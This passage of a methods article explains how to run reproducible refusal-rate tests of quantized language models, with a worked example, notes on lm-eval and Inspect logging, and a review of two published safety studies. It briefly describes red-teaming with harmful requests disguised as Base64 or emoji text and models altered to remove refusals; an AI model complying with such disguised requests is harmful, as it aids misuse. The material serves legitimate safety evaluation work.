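| Conversion | llama.cpp commit e41f2c8…, x86, `-ffp-contract=off`, full commands saved |
| Engine | The same commit, in a container image with digest sha256:3de910ac… |
| Hardware | One NVIDIA L40, driver version saved |
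| Serving | One request at a time, 16-bit KV cache, prefix caching off, no draft model |
| Decoding | Temperature 0, repetition penalty 1.0, presence and frequency penalties 0, at most 512 new tokens |
| Requests | Dataset commit 92ab6f70…, list of the 500 request numbers |
| Prompt text | No system prompt, template date fixed at 1 October 2026, token-ID file with SHA-256 6e05c3d8… |
| Judge | Example-Judge-14B, commit d15b83e6…, bf16, greedy, in a vLLM container with digest sha256:f4472a9b… |
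| Rubric | Version 3, SHA-256 1b9c60f5…, with the labels "refusal", "compliance" and "incoherent" |
| Plan | Primary test, threshold and exclusions, with a dated commit |

A real record would give every hash in full. The tester makes the token-ID file once, with the developer's tokenizer, and sends its contents to every arm. This settles step 4 for all 500 prompts, as long as the number of prompt tokens each engine reports also matches.

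### The prompts, judge and rubric

The last five rows matter as much as the weights. A benchmark on Hugging Face can change while keeping the same name, just as a model can, and evaluation tools don't necessarily guard against this. Hugging Face's *Lighteval documentation* describes a setting for the dataset's revision, but the setting defaults to the latest revision.

The prompt can change even when the dataset is fixed, because a task file determines the words around each request. In lm-eval, a widely used evaluation tool, the person who writes the task file also sets its version number, so somebody could edit the prompt and forget to raise the number. The tester should save the final text of each prompt as well as the task version.

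The judge is also a model, so the record needs the same details for it as for the arms: commit, precision, engine and settings. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) compared judges of several sizes with GPT-5. The smallest, a 4-billion-weight model at about 6 bits per weight, labelled 44% of the failures that GPT-5 considered severe as minor or as no failure. Two larger judges, also quantized, did this for about 10%, and GPT-5 did it for 4% when it judged the same conversations again. The experiment didn't vary the judge's precision, so it doesn't show the effect of quantizing a judge. A record that lists the judge only as "LLM judge" could refer to a model with any of these error rates.

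In the example, the judge labels the replies from all arms in one session, in shuffled order and without the arms' names. If it labelled the bf16 replies in September and the 4-bit replies in October, an update to the judge's software could be mistaken for an effect of quantization. The tester also has the judge label the baseline's replies twice to count how many labels change on identical replies.

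### Five runs and a verdict

| Run | Refusals (of 500) | Refusals lost | Refusals gained | Incoherent replies | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf16, llama.cpp (baseline) | 410 (82.0%) | – | – | 1 | – |
| The same again | 410 (82.0%) | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| bf16, Transformers | 415 (83.0%) | 3 | 8 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 8-bit, llama.cpp | 408 (81.6%) | 9 | 7 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 4-bit, llama.cpp | 386 (77.2%) | 38 | 14 | 3 | 0.001 |

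The losses and gains are relative to the baseline. The repeat changed no labels, so random variation between runs can't explain the changes in the other rows. Transformers and llama.cpp differ by 1 point, which could be chance, and nothing suggests that the conversion to GGUF damaged the model.

The 8-bit copy changed 16 labels with almost no net shift, while the 4-bit copy changed 52, with a net loss of 24 refusals (95% interval of 2.0 to 7.6 percentage points). Three incoherent replies are far too few to explain that loss.

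Before the tester writes the verdict, a person who doesn't know which arm produced which reply labels the 52 pairs that changed and a random 100 that didn't. If the judge makes more mistakes on the 4-bit replies than on the others, the tester can report only that the judge's labels shifted. If the judge's errors are similar in both arms, the verdict could read: "In this llama.cpp build, with greedy decoding, the 4-bit copy's refusal rate on these 500 requests was 4.8 percentage points lower than that of the bf16 weights it was made from. The 8-bit copy showed no measurable drop."

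Attributing the loss to 4-bit rounding depends on the earlier steps. If the 8-bit build had also lost about 5 points, the tester would suspect something that both quantized files share, such as a setting that llama.cpp applies only to quantized weights, because 8-bit rounding errors are normally too small to cause that loss. The 4-bit result would be just as significant, but the tester could no longer attribute it to 4-bit rounding.

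### What lm-eval and Inspect log

Two free tools do much of this record-keeping. lm-eval, short for Language Model Evaluation Harness, comes from the research group EleutherAI, and *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* presents it as a response to the field's reproducibility problems. Inspect comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). This table draws on EleutherAI's *Entry Points*, which includes lm-eval's source code, and UK AISI's *Log Files*:

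| Item | lm-eval | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, the arguments the tester passed, and any details that the engine's connector supplies | Name, and the models in other roles |
| Generation | The settings the tester passed, batch size, device, four random seeds | Generation settings |
| Software and date | Git hash, environment and tokenizer details, date | Time of creation |
| Prompts and replies | All of them, if sample logging is on | All of them, with their scores |
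| Raw requests to the model | Not among the standard entries | The first few per model and all that failed, or every one with `--log-model-api` |
| Repeating the run | By repeating the command | By exporting a configuration file from the log |

An lm-eval results file stored on Hugging Face also has columns for the task versions, a hash for each task, the chat template and the template's hash. Comparing the template hashes of two arms takes seconds.

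Neither tool's standard log is a complete record. The tester has to add the SHA-256 of the weight file, the engine's build options, the container digest, the token IDs, the dataset commit, and the judge's own file and precision. The `eval()` function in UK AISI's *inspect_ai* accepts tags and metadata for such entries. lm-eval also has a metadata argument, but it passes the contents to the task, so a separate file next to the results is safer. The tester can put the dataset revision in `dataset_kwargs`, a field that EleutherAI's *Task Configuration Reference* lists and that lm-eval passes to the function that loads the dataset.

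lm-eval's environment details can also mislead. If lm-eval sends its requests to a llama.cpp server in a container, they describe the computer and packages that run lm-eval, not those in the container.

Several defaults can spoil a comparison without causing an error:

- **Missing replies.** EleutherAI's run configuration leaves sample logging off by default, although the Python function turns it on. Without the individual replies, the tester has two refusal rates and can't run a paired test.
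- **A missing chat template.** lm-eval doesn't apply one unless asked. It prints a warning if the model's arguments contain "inst" or "chat", so Example-3B-Instruct would trigger the warning and a file called q4.gguf would not.
- **Cached replies.** lm-eval can save replies and reuse them later. With this option on, the repeat in step 5 would show zero changes because the model never ran a second time. The cache's file name doesn't include the model, so each arm needs its own cache.
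- **Varying load.** Inspect adjusts the number of simultaneous requests as it runs unless the tester fixes it, which can change the batch size. After a crash, it can keep the finished replies and complete the rest with other connection settings, so one arm may combine two setups.

Inspect is particularly useful when people check the judge's scores, because its log keeps the old and new values of any score they correct, along with the corrector's name and reason.

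EleutherAI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness* describes a script that carries out step 6 for testers who use vLLM. The script checks vLLM's results against those from Transformers, which it treats as the reference because vLLM's output occasionally differs.

### Two published records

Published studies rarely record everything in the example, and their omissions determine which comparisons a reader can trust. Gautam and colleagues built SimpleAudit, a tool for choosing between models when no suitable safety benchmark exists, for example in Norwegian public services. An auditor model questions the model under test over several turns, and a judge grades the conversation from 0 (the most severe failure) to 4. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) tested five models in October 2026 with 300 harmful requests in plain text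 and six altered forms, such as text with emojis or Base64 encoding.

| Item | SimpleAudit | Maddula |
|---|---|---|
| Model files | Names and quantization levels, no hashes | Ollama tags, quantization levels for four of the five models, no hashes |
| Engine | llama.cpp at commit d6f3030 for the main tests | Ollama, without a version |
| Decoding | Every sampling setting, no seeds | Each model's Ollama defaults, one reply per prompt |
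| Prompts | Versioned scenarios, from which the auditor writes its questions | A fixed dataset, archived as version 1.0.0 |
| Judge | Mostly local models, with names, quantization levels and settings | Two hosted models, with names and settings |
| Replies | Published in full | Withheld |
| Hardware | Varied between experiments | The author's own, without details |

SimpleAudit's archive lets anyone recompute the published scores or have another judge grade the same conversations, but not confirm that they have the same weights. This matters somewhat for the tool's main validation, which compares ordinary models with versions altered to remove refusals. The ordinary GGUF files came from Unsloth and the altered ones from another publisher, HauhauCS. Both are labeled Q6_K, which doesn't guarantee that they were quantized the same way. A difference in quantization is very unlikely to explain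 why the tool separated the two groups almost perfectly in most tests, but it could matter in a comparison where the expected shift is 5 points.

Pairing is also weaker in SimpleAudit because the auditor's questions depend on the model's answers. Two arms start from the same scenario but soon receive different questions, so the token-ID check works only for the opening prompt.

Maddula's prompts are easier to reproduce, but the models didn't all receive the same ones. To save time, Maddula added "Please limit your response to 75 words." to every prompt for Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 3 4B and Mistral 7B, but not for the two Llama models. This makes comparisons between models less reliable, as Maddula acknowledges, but doesn't affect comparisons within a model, since the sentence appears in all seven forms of a request. On the plain requests, Mistral complied harmfully 91.0% of the time and Llama 3.1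 8B 0.7%, a gap that a length limit could hardly produce. Gemma 3 4B's 7.3% and Llama 3.2 3B's 3.3% are close enough that the extra sentence might account for the difference.

The same shortcut would be tempting in a quantization test if the bf16 arm ran much more slowly than the 4-bit one, but the token-ID check would reveal it immediately.

Maddula also tested a sixth model, GPT-OSS 20B, and used different generation settings for part of the run. That part produced 490 empty replies, including all 300 to the Base64 prompts. Maddula reran 46 of its prompts, including 22 that had produced empty replies, without a length limit and got text every time. Maddula labelled unclassifiable replies separately, so the empty replies didn't give the model a perfect safety score. The main analysis excludes this model.

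### Pinning one setup and varying it

A result from such a tightly pinned setup may not hold in any other. The 4.8-point loss comes from one engine build, one GPU model, greedy decoding and no system prompt, and hardly any user will have exactly that combination. Gautam and colleagues accept this limit for their own tool, treating any change to the scenarios, rubric, auditor, judge or settings as creating a new instrument whose scores aren't directly comparable with the old ones.

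In their data, Qwen3.5 4B averaged 23 points out of 100 on four sets of Norwegian scenarios and Gemma 3 4B averaged 17. With the same judge, the averages on three English sets were 68 and 8. Qwen scored higher in both languages, but its lead was 6 points in Norwegian and 60 in English. A comparison that pinned only the Norwegian scenarios would therefore have ranked the models in the same order as the English sets but greatly underestimated the gap on them. The sets also differ in subject, so language may not be the only reason the gap changed.

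This is a good reason to test more than one setup, but it doesn't count against pinning. The pinned comparison identifies what caused the difference in one setup. The tester then changes one part of that setup in both arms and measures the difference again. Each change requires two runs, because the 4-bit run in the new setup needs a bf16 run for comparison.

| Change to both arms | Extra runs |
|---|---|
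| 16 simultaneous requests instead of one | 2 |
| A typical system prompt | 2 |
| Another GPU model | 2 |
| Temperature 0.7, ten replies per prompt | 20 |
| A second judge for the stored replies | 0 |

The pinned comparison took five runs, three more than the minimum of one per arm. The variations bring the total to 31 runs, or 15,500 replies, which take 8.6 hours instead of 1.4 at an assumed two seconds per reply. Testing every combination of the first three changes would show whether they interact, but it would take 16 greedy runs instead of eight (both counts include the two original arms).

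Adding a second judge takes little extra compute because the tester already has the replies. In SimpleAudit, the judge accounted for about 18% of a run's tokens.

Sampling makes each reply partly random, so a precise comparison takes more runs. If two runs of the same model disagree as often as Kaya's did (on 18.9% of prompts), a shift measured on 500 prompts with one run per arm has a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points from sampling alone. Ten runs per arm reduce it to about 0.6.

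Gautam and colleagues also settled on ten runs, but their evidence for that number is weaker than it looks. For ordinary models, a scenario's score from one run was typically 8.3 points from its ten-run average, while the average of nine runs was typically 0.9 points away. Those nine runs are among the ten, so the two averages must be close. If the runs are independent, the 8.3-point gap implies that a ten-run average is still typically about 2.8 points from the scenario's long-run score.

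Suppose that with a system prompt the 4-bit copy loses 26 refusals and gains 20, a net loss of 1.2 points (*p* = 0.46). This loss isn't significant, while the loss without the system prompt was, but that alone doesn't show that the prompt removed the problem. The right test compares the two losses with each other. They differ by 3.6 points, with a standard error of about 2.0 if the two comparisons are treated as independent, so *p* is about 0.07. The system prompt may have helped, but the tester would need more requests to be confident of it.

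A tester who can't do the extra runs can instead assign each request at random to one of, say, four setups, using the same setup for both arms. The main test then needs only two runs to estimate the average shift over all four setups. With 125 requests per setup, the standard error within each one is about twice as large as before, so the tester can detect a loss that persists on average but can rarely identify which setup is responsible.
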